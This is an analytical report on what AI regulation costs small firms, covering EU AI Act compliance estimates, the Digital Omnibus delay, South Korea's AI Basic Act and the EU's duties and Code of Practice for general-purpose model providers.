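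The last step before release is registration in an EU database, which should take little time. Once the product is in use, the firm must monitor it and report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the firm may have to report itself if it discovers that its rankings discriminate.

### Where the 17% and €400,000 came from

Both figures that dominate the debate come from one study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out for the Commission in late 2020 with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The Commission published it on 21 April 2021, together with its proposal for the Act. Some of the first reports left out the study's conditions. For example, DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* gave the 17% as a share of "total AI investment costs".

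CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (September 2021) explains the 17% figure. It applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems; the Commission expected 5–15%. The full 17% applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. A company that routinely tests its software for accuracy, for instance, would pay less. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the Commission's own impact assessment put the cost at 6–10% of the investment in a high-risk system, including the cost of checking compliance.

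CEPS wrote its clarification in response to *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), a report for the Center for Data Innovation. The centre is part of ITIF, a Washington think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Mueller estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

CEPS thought Mueller had probably reached €31 billion by taking 17% of a high forecast of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025, which would have been about €182 billion. If only a tenth of that investment went into high-risk systems, the compliance cost would be €3.1 billion, even if none of the companies already had any safeguards.

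Mueller also counted about 35% of the economy as high-risk by adding up whole sectors such as education, finance and health. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. CEPS was defending its own work, but the text of the proposal supports it on both points. Mueller's best reply, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), was that everything depends on what share of AI systems regulators will treat as high-risk, which nobody knew. That share affects the total cost to Europe, but not whether the hiring firm's only product counts as high-risk, because that product is already on the list.

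Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* estimates that a typical small or mid-sized business would pay up to €400,000 to comply if it deployed a high-risk system. That figure does not appear in the CEPS study, which estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the higher set-up cost to one year of maintenance, which gives €401,400.

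The €400,000 is therefore a high estimate of the first-year cost of one duty for a company with no quality management system. Later years would cost much less, and a second product could use the same system. The figure excludes the other duties, so a company starting from nothing might pay more than €400,000 in total.

Commission staff told journalists that they had left quality management out of their assessment because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, and that including it would be "misleading". This is plausible for a maker of medical devices, which needs a quality system under other laws, but much less so for a 12-person software company. CEPS itself called quality management costs relevant, "especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* criticises the Commission's analysis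 and comments on Mueller's, which it attributes to a "high-profile US lobbyist".

Both figures are still cited without their full conditions. Yew and colleagues write that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and then, "put differently", that it could add as much as 17% to development costs. They keep "as much as" and limit the 17% to affected projects, but they omit that both figures assume a company with no compliance measures in place. The two figures are also separate estimates, so "put differently" is wrong. €400,000 would be 17% of the cost of a system that took about €2.35 million to develop, far more than most small firms spend.

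The €31 billion figure was also still in use in March 2026, when the head of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE published the article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), although that sum may come from a different calculation.

### What the hiring firm might pay

The ten-person company in the earlier example had a yearly budget of €1.5 million, or €150,000 per person. At that rate, the 12-person firm spends €1.8 million a year. If four of its people spent a year building the product, the development cost is €600,000. The table applies the published estimates to this firm under three sets of assumptions.

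| | Already has a quality system | Starts from nothing, lower estimates | Starts from nothing, higher estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the product | €36,000 (6%) | €60,000 (10%) | €102,000 (17%) |
| Setting up quality management | €0 | €193,000 | €330,000 |
| Maintaining it in the first year | €0 | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| First-year total | €36,000 | €324,400 | €503,400 |
| Share of one year's budget | 2% | 18% | 28% |
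| Total over five years | €36,000 | €610,000 | €789,000 |
| Share of five years' budget | 0.4% | 6.8% | 8.8% |

The cost of the quality management system accounts for most of the 14-fold gap between the lowest and highest first-year totals. Even the highest total would be 0.05% of spending for a rival with a €1 billion budget.

The highest total probably overstates the cost because it treats the quality system and the product requirements as entirely separate, although both include testing and risk management. The lowest total is too low for most startups of this kind because it is based on a firm that already has written procedures for everything the Act requires. The five-year totals don't cover rebuilding the product, after which the firm would have to pay some of the product costs again.

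The result also depends on what the percentage applies to. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, recalculated the cost for small and medium-sized companies. In one scenario, they used spending on research and development instead of the market value of AI. If the hiring firm's product were worth €2 million, 17% would be €340,000, more than three times the €102,000 in the table.

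CEPS made its estimates before the Commission proposed the Act. Since then, lawmakers have changed the text and added easier terms for small firms, and a published standard may make a quality system cheaper to set up. The table is therefore a guide to which duties are expensive rather than a prediction of costs. By these estimates, quality management accounts for most of the cost to a firm with no existing procedures, so relief for small firms will help most if it makes quality management cheaper.

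### Relief for small firms

The EU counts a company as an SME if it has fewer than 250 employees and at most €50 million in yearly revenue or €43 million in assets. A microenterprise has fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in revenue or assets. SMEs, including microenterprises, must follow the high-risk rules but get easier ways to comply.

The original Act allowed only microenterprises to follow parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way, so the 12-person firm was too big. According to the European Commission's *Article 63*, all SMEs without "partner" or "linked" enterprises have qualified since the Omnibus. A startup could lose the benefit if a large software company bought a quarter of its shares, although the EU's definition generally makes an exception for venture capital funds. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which elements SMEs may simplify.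 If simplification halved both the set-up and the maintenance cost, the middle column's first-year total would fall from €324,400 to €192,200, or 11% of the firm's budget.

SMEs may also submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create. The form saves writing time, but the firm still has to do the tests that the documentation describes.

The EU requires each country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, its own or shared with others, by 2 August 2027. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. It can't be fined under the Act for what it does there if it follows the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith. SMEs based in the EU get priority access to the sandboxes, training and a channel for questions, according to the European Commission's *Article 62*. A trial could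 show the hiring firm what an authority expects of its bias tests. But the sandboxes may open only four months before the duties begin, and the Act does not guarantee every applicant a place.

Other help is less useful to the hiring firm. SMEs pay lower fees for conformity assessment, but it assesses itself and pays no assessor. The EU's AI Office may open a sandbox for companies that develop both the model and the product built on it, which excludes a firm that rents its model from another company. Free guidance may be more useful. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a *Quality management system guideline* with a self-assessment questionnaire.

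The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and SMEs the lower. If the hiring firm has €2 million in revenue, its maximum fine is €60,000, which is less than CEPS's estimate of the annual cost of maintaining a quality system.

The fine alone therefore gives a small firm little financial reason to comply. Firms face stronger pressure from authorities, who can take a product off the market, and from customers, who may ask for the compliance paperwork before they buy. An employer with a legal department is unlikely to choose hiring software without a CE mark once the rules apply.

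### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. It became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, and mainly delayed those rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

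In the preamble, EU lawmakers explain that compliance had been more burdensome than expected because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Small firms had made the same complaint. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* reports that only eight of the 27 member states had clearly named the authorities that were supposed to advise companies. The association argued that large model providers had compliance teams that could cope with the uncertainty, while a small firm had to guess and might have to redo the work.

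*Making digital regulation work*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, recommended a delay of at least 12 months because implementing a single standard takes 6 to 12 months and European standards bodies were considering about 35 for the Act. The hiring firm gets a 16-month delay. EN 18286 has been out since July, so the firm has enough time to set up its quality system if it starts soon. Any standards that appear late in 2027 will come too late for it to use properly.

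The Omnibus also created a category, "small mid-caps", for companies that have outgrown the SME limits. It is meant to soften the jump in duties when a company grows, a problem that French labour law created at 50 employees. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in revenue or no more than €129 million in assets. They may use the simplified documentation form, they get the lower of the two maximum fines for most breaches, and authorities must take their size into account when judging their quality systems. They don't get the lower maximum fine for using AI in ways the Act bans. They also don't get the simplified quality management open to SMEs, so a firm that hires its 250th employee will still lose the relief on its most expensive duty.

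The EU will give machinery makers a different kind of relief by writing the AI requirements into the machinery safety law instead, so a startup that builds software for industrial robots will mostly have one set of rules to follow. Medical devices, for which Bonefeld-Dahl had also sought relief, stay under the Act, but the Commission can remove requirements that duplicate existing ones.

### Who bears the cost of the delay

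Critics of the Omnibus argue that weaker duties give less protection to the people whom AI systems assess. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief published the month before the proposal, accepted that the rules needed simplifying but called for clearer wording and fewer loopholes rather than deregulation, and warned against undermining fundamental rights. The legislators maintain that they have not lowered protection.

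A small firm that uses the simplified documentation form still has to manage risks, check its data for bias, keep logs and allow human oversight. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for those safeguards, whether the hiring software comes from a startup or a multinational. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in the meantime, but without logs or documentation, a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove that the software treated them unfairly.

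The rule for products already on sale weakens protection further. The high-risk duties will apply to a system sold before the start date only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the hiring firm launches in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it may never have to comply for its private customers, while a competitor that launches the same product in January 2028 must comply from the first day.

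This favours companies with products already on the market, many of them large, over the newest startups. It also gives firms a reason to postpone improvements, including ones that would make their rankings fairer. The advantage may not last long for software built on language models, because suppliers retire old models and developers then have to rebuild their products. How long it lasts will depend on what authorities consider a significant change.

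The Omnibus did add one duty. From 2 December 2026, a year before the rules for hiring software take effect, the EU bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and those that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It has no exemption for size, so a two-person company offering an image generator has to take precautions, such as filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse.

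The hiring firm now depends heavily on the Commission delivering its guidance on time. The first delay happened because standards and authorities were not ready on schedule. The template for the plan to monitor products in use is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the firm needs it. The Omnibus sets no deadline for the simplified documentation form or for the guidelines on simplified quality management, which could save the firm the most money.

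## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its startups

South Korea, co-host of the Seoul summit, has had a general AI law in force since 22 January 2026, 22 months before the EU's rules for hiring software are due to start. Its startups therefore have ten months of experience with the law, while European startups have only forecasts of how the EU's rules will affect them. But Korean startups have not yet faced the law's penalties, because the government is suspending nearly all of them for at least the first year.

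Hosting the summit may have sped up the law's passage. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) suggests that politicians wanted to be at the forefront of AI safety after the summit. But most of the AI Basic Act does not concern frontier models.

### Labels, sensitive uses and very large models

The Act has three layers of duties, and the government sets the details through an enforcement decree and guidelines. Which layer applies depends on the AI's output, use or training compute, not on the company's headcount or revenue.

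Most startups face the act's labelling rules, which require a company that offers generative AI to tell users that its output is AI-generated. According to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*, which covers a government briefing held just before the law took effect, this duty falls on whoever serves the final user. A startup that uses OpenAI's model to make advertising images must therefore label the images itself. The rules are strictest for deepfakes that viewers could mistake for real recordings. For text and other ordinary output, a company may put the label in metadata that only software reads.

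조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that a company that marks AI-generated content invisibly must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made it. Critics say this makes the invisible method almost useless in practice.

The second layer covers "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. It applies in ten areas, including health care, energy, transport, education, hiring and lending, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). A company judges for itself whether its product qualifies, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. The ministry has 30 days to answer, with an extension of up to 30 more. If the product qualifies, the company must tell users about the AI, manage its risks, protect users and keep people in charge of it.

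Although hiring is on the list, the ministry said at the January briefing that it would consider only AI that works without human intervention, and that only self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above, which need no driver, currently qualified. On that reading, the ten-person hiring firm from the earlier examples has no high-impact duties in Korea as long as a recruiter makes the decision, though the same product is high-risk in the EU.

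The third layer covers very large models. According to 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, a system must meet all three conditions: it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of grave harm to basic rights. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce the risks and monitor the system continuously. The developer may also have to report the results to the ministry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley.

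In January the ministry said that effectively no model, Korean or foreign, met this standard. That is debatable for foreign models, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and a few others exceed 10^26 FLOP, though the ministry may have relied on the other two conditions. There is less doubt about Korean models. Kim Hyun, a member of parliament who works on AI law, said in September that the debate about slowing down AI concerned companies already at the frontier, while Korea was still building models of its own (오마이뉴스, *AI로 인류 멸종? 한국은 다른 것부터 고민해야 한다*). Even Naver, which has published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments, therefore probably has no model that meets the standard.

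The ministry estimated that the Act covers about 1,800 of Korea's roughly 2,500 AI companies. Almost all of the covered companies face only the labelling duty, because very few fall under the other two layers.

### What startups expected

Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 AI startups shortly before the law took effect and published the results in December 2025. Only 2% had a plan for complying and were preparing to carry it out. Another 48.5% did not know the details of the law and had not prepared, and the same share knew the law but had not done enough. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* also gives the provisions that respondents considered most restrictive:

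| Provision | Share of startups |
|---|---|
| Certification of reliability and safety | 27.7% |
| Transparency about datasets | 23.8% |
| Designation, registration and checking of high-risk AI | 17.8% |
| Labelling of generative AI output | 15.8% |

The startups most often attributed these burdens to unclear standards. They did not know how far the duty to notify users went, what counted as generative AI, or how the government would decide whether a product was high-impact. Startup Alliance concluded that most companies found the uncertainty harder to deal with than the rules.

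The survey is small, and the group that ran it was then asking the government to soften the decree. Nearly half the respondents said they did not know the details of the law, so their ranking of its provisions is partly guesswork. They ranked labelling last of the four, although it is the duty most of them would face.

Among other things, the group asked the government to measure compute per model. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft decree applied the threshold to an AI "system". A product built on a rented model is also a system, so the group presumably did not want startups to become responsible for the size of somebody else's model.

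Lawmakers passed the Act long before it took effect, but companies saw the details late. An official of the Korea Internet Corporations Association complained in The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) that the government would finish the decree only shortly before the start date, which would be "particularly overwhelming for startups". The guidelines came out one day before the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes a Mr. A, the only person handling policy at an AI startup, who had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read and could do almost nothing else. He thought his company was lucky because many startups had nobody in that role.

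### Fines, the grace period and the help desk

Breaking the labelling rules can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,400. That is a little over 1% of the yearly budget of a ten-person company that spends €1.5 million, and far below the EU's maximum fines. The ministry can also issue corrective or suspension orders, and a company that ignores one risks a fine.

*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but postponed investigations and fines for at least a year. The exceptions are cases of serious harm, such as deaths or grave violations of human rights.

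The AI Basic Act Help Desk, which an industry association runs for the ministry, has advised companies since the day the law took effect. It treats enquiries as confidential and aims to answer ordinary ones within 72 hours and legal ones within 14 days. The government also briefed about 200 startup employees in Seoul on 28 January. At the end of March the ministry published a free casebook that explains how it reaches its answers, with a checklist for companies that have no compliance staff.

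The AI Basic Act support desk took 552 enquiries by phone and online in its first ten weeks, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 지원데스크, 주간 상담 3분의 1로 '뚝'* (2026). The weekly number fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth. The subjects of the online enquiries also changed after the first ten days, which ZDNet Korea covered in *AI 기본법 지원데스크, 스타트업 '법적 불확실성' 걷어낸다*.

| Online enquiries | First ten days | Total by late September |
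|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 94 | 461 |
| Labelling and other transparency duties | 53 (56%) | 212 (46%) |
| Whether a product is high-impact | 16 (17%) | 117 (25%) |

Online enquiries about the law averaged 29 a week until the end of March and fewer than seven a week over the next six months. The ministry took the early decline as a sign that companies understood the law better. Companies may also have become less worried about it because no one was checking compliance.

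Small and venture companies made up 36.2% of those who asked online, and large companies 32.7%. Since there are far fewer large companies, they were much more likely to ask. This does not fit one industry source's view that large firms were preparing by themselves while startups were counting on the desk. Asia Business Daily reported that startups found it very hard to submit internal company information and technical material to the government, and one startup representative said that smaller companies found it harder. That difficulty may help explain why, by September, the ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a product was high-impact, although 117 enquiries had raised the subject.

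### Ten months of changes

The first amendments, which took effect on 21 July together with a revised decree, mostly added support, including a preference for AI products in public purchasing. A company can obtain a certificate that its product uses AI, which has earned extra points in some public tenders since August. The certificate also exempts the company from showing past deliveries for certain software contracts, according to 뉴스토마토's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026). This exemption should help startups most, because a new company has no past deliveries to show. Officials who buy AI products that turn out badly are not liable unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence, according to 머니투데이's *경력단절·지방 중기 재직자도 AI 취약계층…AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). This gives them less reason to prefer a well-known supplier.

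The Act may change further, as members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would have model developers add the machine-readable mark and leave the visible label to the companies that build services on their models. This would help startups that rent a model, because they often cannot put a hidden watermark in its output. Other bills would add duties, for instance on companies whose AI agents connect to outside systems.

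By 19 October, members of the current parliament had introduced 477 bills that mention AI. In November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and should make the rules predictable for companies.

Nobody appears to have been fined under the Act so far, and no startup is known to have withdrawn a product because of it. Penalties are on hold, however, so this is weak evidence of how hard the duties are to meet. Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance said that more startups were treating their technology as high-impact from the development stage, in case the government later classified it that way. These startups are taking on the duties for high-impact AI even though the Act may not require them to.

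### The case that the law asks too little

The vague wording that startups complain about also worries critics who want better protection for the public. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports an example that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, gave at a seminar in November. The Act applies to businesses that provide AI, so a bank that builds its own AI to decide on loans could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then not tell applicants that AI was involved, and rejected applicants who do not know this have little chance of challenging the result. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not claim that such a bank is exempt.

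The gap would also affect startups. A startup that sold the bank this software would clearly be providing AI, so a law that covered the startup but missed the bank's own system would favour companies big enough to build for themselves. Korea's association of large companies has asked the ministry to treat in-house AI that is not high-impact differently from commercial services, according to 조, in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*. The association also wants a company that turns a general AI product into a high-impact one to take over responsibility for the risks. Under that rule, a startup that built hiring software on a general model could not pass the responsibility back to its supplier.

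At the same seminar Jeong Jun-hwa, who researches legislation for the National Assembly, criticised the Act for including too little on compensation for victims and on how developers and operators share responsibility when an AI agent causes harm. Jeong also warned against adding rules before the government has studied their effects. But a member of the left-wing Progressive Party has proposed that AI with a major influence on job assignments, workloads and personnel decisions should count as high-impact.

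The ministry's narrow reading in January gives these critics their best argument. If only driverless vehicles qualify, the Act's strongest protections for job applicants and borrowers have little practical effect. A recruiter who follows the software's ranking without much thought may be enough to keep the product out of the second layer. Kang said it was still unclear how much an AI score has to influence a human decision before the rules apply.

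### Uncertainty or the duties?

Uncertainty about what the law requires has so far been a larger burden for the ordinary Korean startup than the labelling duty or its fine. The duty is modest, the fine is small, and the ministry is not collecting it. If an employee at the ten-person company spent two months working out the law's requirements, that time would cost about €25,000 at the €150,000 a year per employee assumed earlier, more than the maximum labelling fine.

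The ministry compiled its casebook because companies asked more about how the provisions applied to their own products than about what they meant. The confusion persisted. In September a law professor at Hanyang University was still calling for a binding definition of the "significant impact" that makes AI high-impact, and in November Kang could not say with confidence whether the category covered insurance pricing or automated share trading.

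But the comparison is uneven, because hardly any company has had to meet the heavier duties. A startup making software for driverless vehicles would probably spend far more on managing risks and supervising its system than on reading guidelines, though no survey has measured either cost in money. Uncertainty about what counts as high-impact AI is also expensive only because the label brings duties.

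The ministry aims to publish revised guidelines on high-impact AI in January 2027, and by the middle of the year at the latest, but the grace period on fines could end as early as 22 January. If it ends before the guidelines are published, startups could be fined before they can tell whether the rules cover them. Extending the grace period would avoid that, but borrowers and job applicants would wait longer for protection that the ministry has so far hardly applied to them.

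## The EU's rules for general-purpose models and their easements for small providers

The EU sorts general-purpose models by training compute, and its first duties start at about 10^23 FLOP, which a well-funded startup can reach. South Korea's duties for very large models start a thousand times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and probably apply to no Korean company. The EU duties have been in force since 2 August 2025. They apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for, so the Digital Omnibus did not delay them when it delayed the high-risk rules.

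### The two thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the law. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video. Training a small model, with one billion parameters, typically takes about that much compute.

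The test is only a guide. A model that can do only one thing, such as transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather, is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. In exceptional cases, a versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count.

Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever puts it on the EU market under their own name, has four basic duties:

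- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give firms that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties depends on the firm's size. The documentation and copyright duties also cover general-purpose models of every size. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, noted this in *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), which criticised the planned copyright measures as too restrictive.

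The second threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

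A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. But the Commission compares the model with the best at the time rather than with a fixed level, so a company well behind the leaders has a better case each year.

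The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The power to designate matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer must count the compute used for its own training and for generating any non-public training data, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A small firm could therefore use distillation to build a very capable model and stay far below 10^25, and the Commission would probably have to designate the model for the heavier duties to apply.

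### How much fine-tuning makes a startup a provider?

A firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the change is significant. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a startup downloads a model with 30 billion parameters, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so the original training took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The startup would become a provider if it used more than a third of that, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, to modify the model.

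The startup fine-tunes the model on 100,000 legal contracts of 10,000 tokens each, in three passes. That is 3 billion tokens and takes 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the limit. A hundred chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second, would finish in an hour and a half. To become a provider, the startup would have to run them for more than three months.

Often the maker has not published the compute. If the startup can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit.

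| What the startup knows about the original model | It becomes a provider above | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute was about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 104 days |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 days |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 386 days |

In the middle row, the limit for the same model is 27 times lower if the startup cannot estimate how much compute the supplier used, so a supplier's secrecy can make the rule stricter. The contract job would still use less than a sixtieth of that lower limit.

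A startup whose changes do pass the threshold only has to document those changes and the data it added. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that firms making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". But anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk heavily enough takes on the full duties for the new version, including notifying the Commission, because the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

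If a startup fine-tunes a model through the supplier's online service, the supplier may count as the modifier because it controls the weights. The Commission decides this case by case. It concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, but expects more to reach that level as firms spend more on modifying models.

A startup can also become a provider without training anything. Some developers prohibit any use of their model in the EU. If a firm obtains such a model elsewhere, builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document a model it did not make, possibly without access to the information it needs. Small American firms that sell to Europeans therefore have reason to check a model's licence before building on it.

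### What open-source developers are spared

A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation, prepare information for firms that build on the model or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

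To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Banning commercial use or requiring large users to buy a separate licence disqualifies the model. Restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable if they are proportionate.

The developer also must not charge for the model, which is the hardest condition for a small company that needs income. It may sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model. It loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model free but charges businesses, or if people can reach the model only through its own paid website. Sales between two microenterprises don't count as charging.

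The exemption removes the easier paperwork. The law firm Skadden (2025) notes that the Commission's documentation template recommends limits of 200 or 300 words for most fields. A company that collected its data from the open web would probably find the training summary and the copyright policy harder, and it must produce both whatever licence it uses.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms. Independent experts appointed by the Commission turned them into specific measures in a voluntary Code of Practice, which has three chapters and was published on 10 July 2025.

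The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* consists mainly of the documentation form. Signatories keep each version of the form for ten years after releasing the model. They also answer requests from firms that build on the model, normally within 14 days.

Under the copyright chapter, signatories write a single copyright policy document, don't bypass paywalls when collecting data, skip known piracy sites and obey websites' machine-readable instructions to stay out. They also take steps to keep the model from reproducing protected works and give rightsholders a way to complain. The European Commission text says measures should be "proportionate to the size of providers" and take startups' interests into account.

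The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is by far the longest chapter of the code of practice and concerns only models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework similar to the one required by the Seoul commitments, but also sends it unredacted to the EU's AI Office. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

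According to one recital, "simplified ways of compliance" for small and medium-sized firms should be possible "as proportionate". The concrete easements are modest. These firms, and the small mid-caps just above them in size, may:

- put less detail in the model report, as far as their size and capacity require;
- make one board member responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee;
- let the board check the risk process itself, without an internal audit department;
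- ask the AI Office for support in working with outside evaluators.

None of these easements reduces the number of tests or the skill needed to run them. Well-funded companies can also qualify for them, because a firm has to meet only one of the EU's two financial limits. An independent laboratory with 200 staff, almost no revenue and €1 billion in the bank would qualify.

Easements based on capability, which are open to firms of any size, help a company behind the frontier more than those based on size. A model is exempt from the security measures if anyone can download a more capable one. A developer can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. This requires detailed knowledge of the earlier model, including its weights, so the earlier model will usually be one of the developer's own or an open-weight one.

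### The small signatories and their reasons

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. Meta is not on it.

The Commission doesn't publish the companies' sizes, so the sorting below is an estimate.

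| Type of company | Signatories of the whole Code |
|---|---|
| Large companies and members of large groups | Almawave, Amazon, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, ServiceNow |
| AI developers with large investments behind them | Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral AI, OpenAI, WRITER |
| Probably small or medium-sized | AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias |

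About a third of the signatories, seven in all, are therefore small in the EU's sense, though Domyn and LINAGORA are the least certain cases. Only the transparency and copyright chapters are likely to matter to them, because training a model above 10^25 FLOP would be out of proportion to their resources. Any of them may still follow parts of the safety chapter voluntarily.

Signing the Code helps a small provider most in its dealings with the Commission, which will focus on whether signatories follow it. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. The Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Code is a temporary way to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, and only those standards give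 a "presumption of conformity". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstated the benefit of signing when it used that term.

Signing also adds little work, since a small provider has to document its model and respect copyright law anyway. Some may sign to attract customers or improve their reputation. Pleias and Bria AI promote their models as trained on openly licensed or licensed material, so the copyright chapter supports their sales pitch. A customer that must document its own high-risk product also has good reason to prefer a supplier that has promised answers within 14 days. Nobody seems to have surveyed the small signatories about their motives, so these explanations are inferences from what the Code offers.

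### What the safety chapter might cost

There appears to be no published estimate of what the safety chapter costs a small company, but the cost of one part, the evaluations, can be roughly calculated from the text. Under the chapter, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and evaluators should have a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or similar qualifications. If three people each spent 20 days on each of the four listed risks, they would work 240 days in total, a little over a year's work for one person. At the €150,000 per employee assumed for the hiring firm, that would cost about €165,000.

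The real cost would be higher, because this figure leaves out computing, outside evaluators, security and the reports. The developer also has to update its report on its most capable model every six months, unless little has changed.

Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, that costs €5.6 million, so the evaluation staff would add about 3%. A firm that can pay for that much training can probably pay for the tests. The tests are a heavier burden for a firm whose model the Commission designates even though it is below the threshold, because the firm may have spent far less on training.

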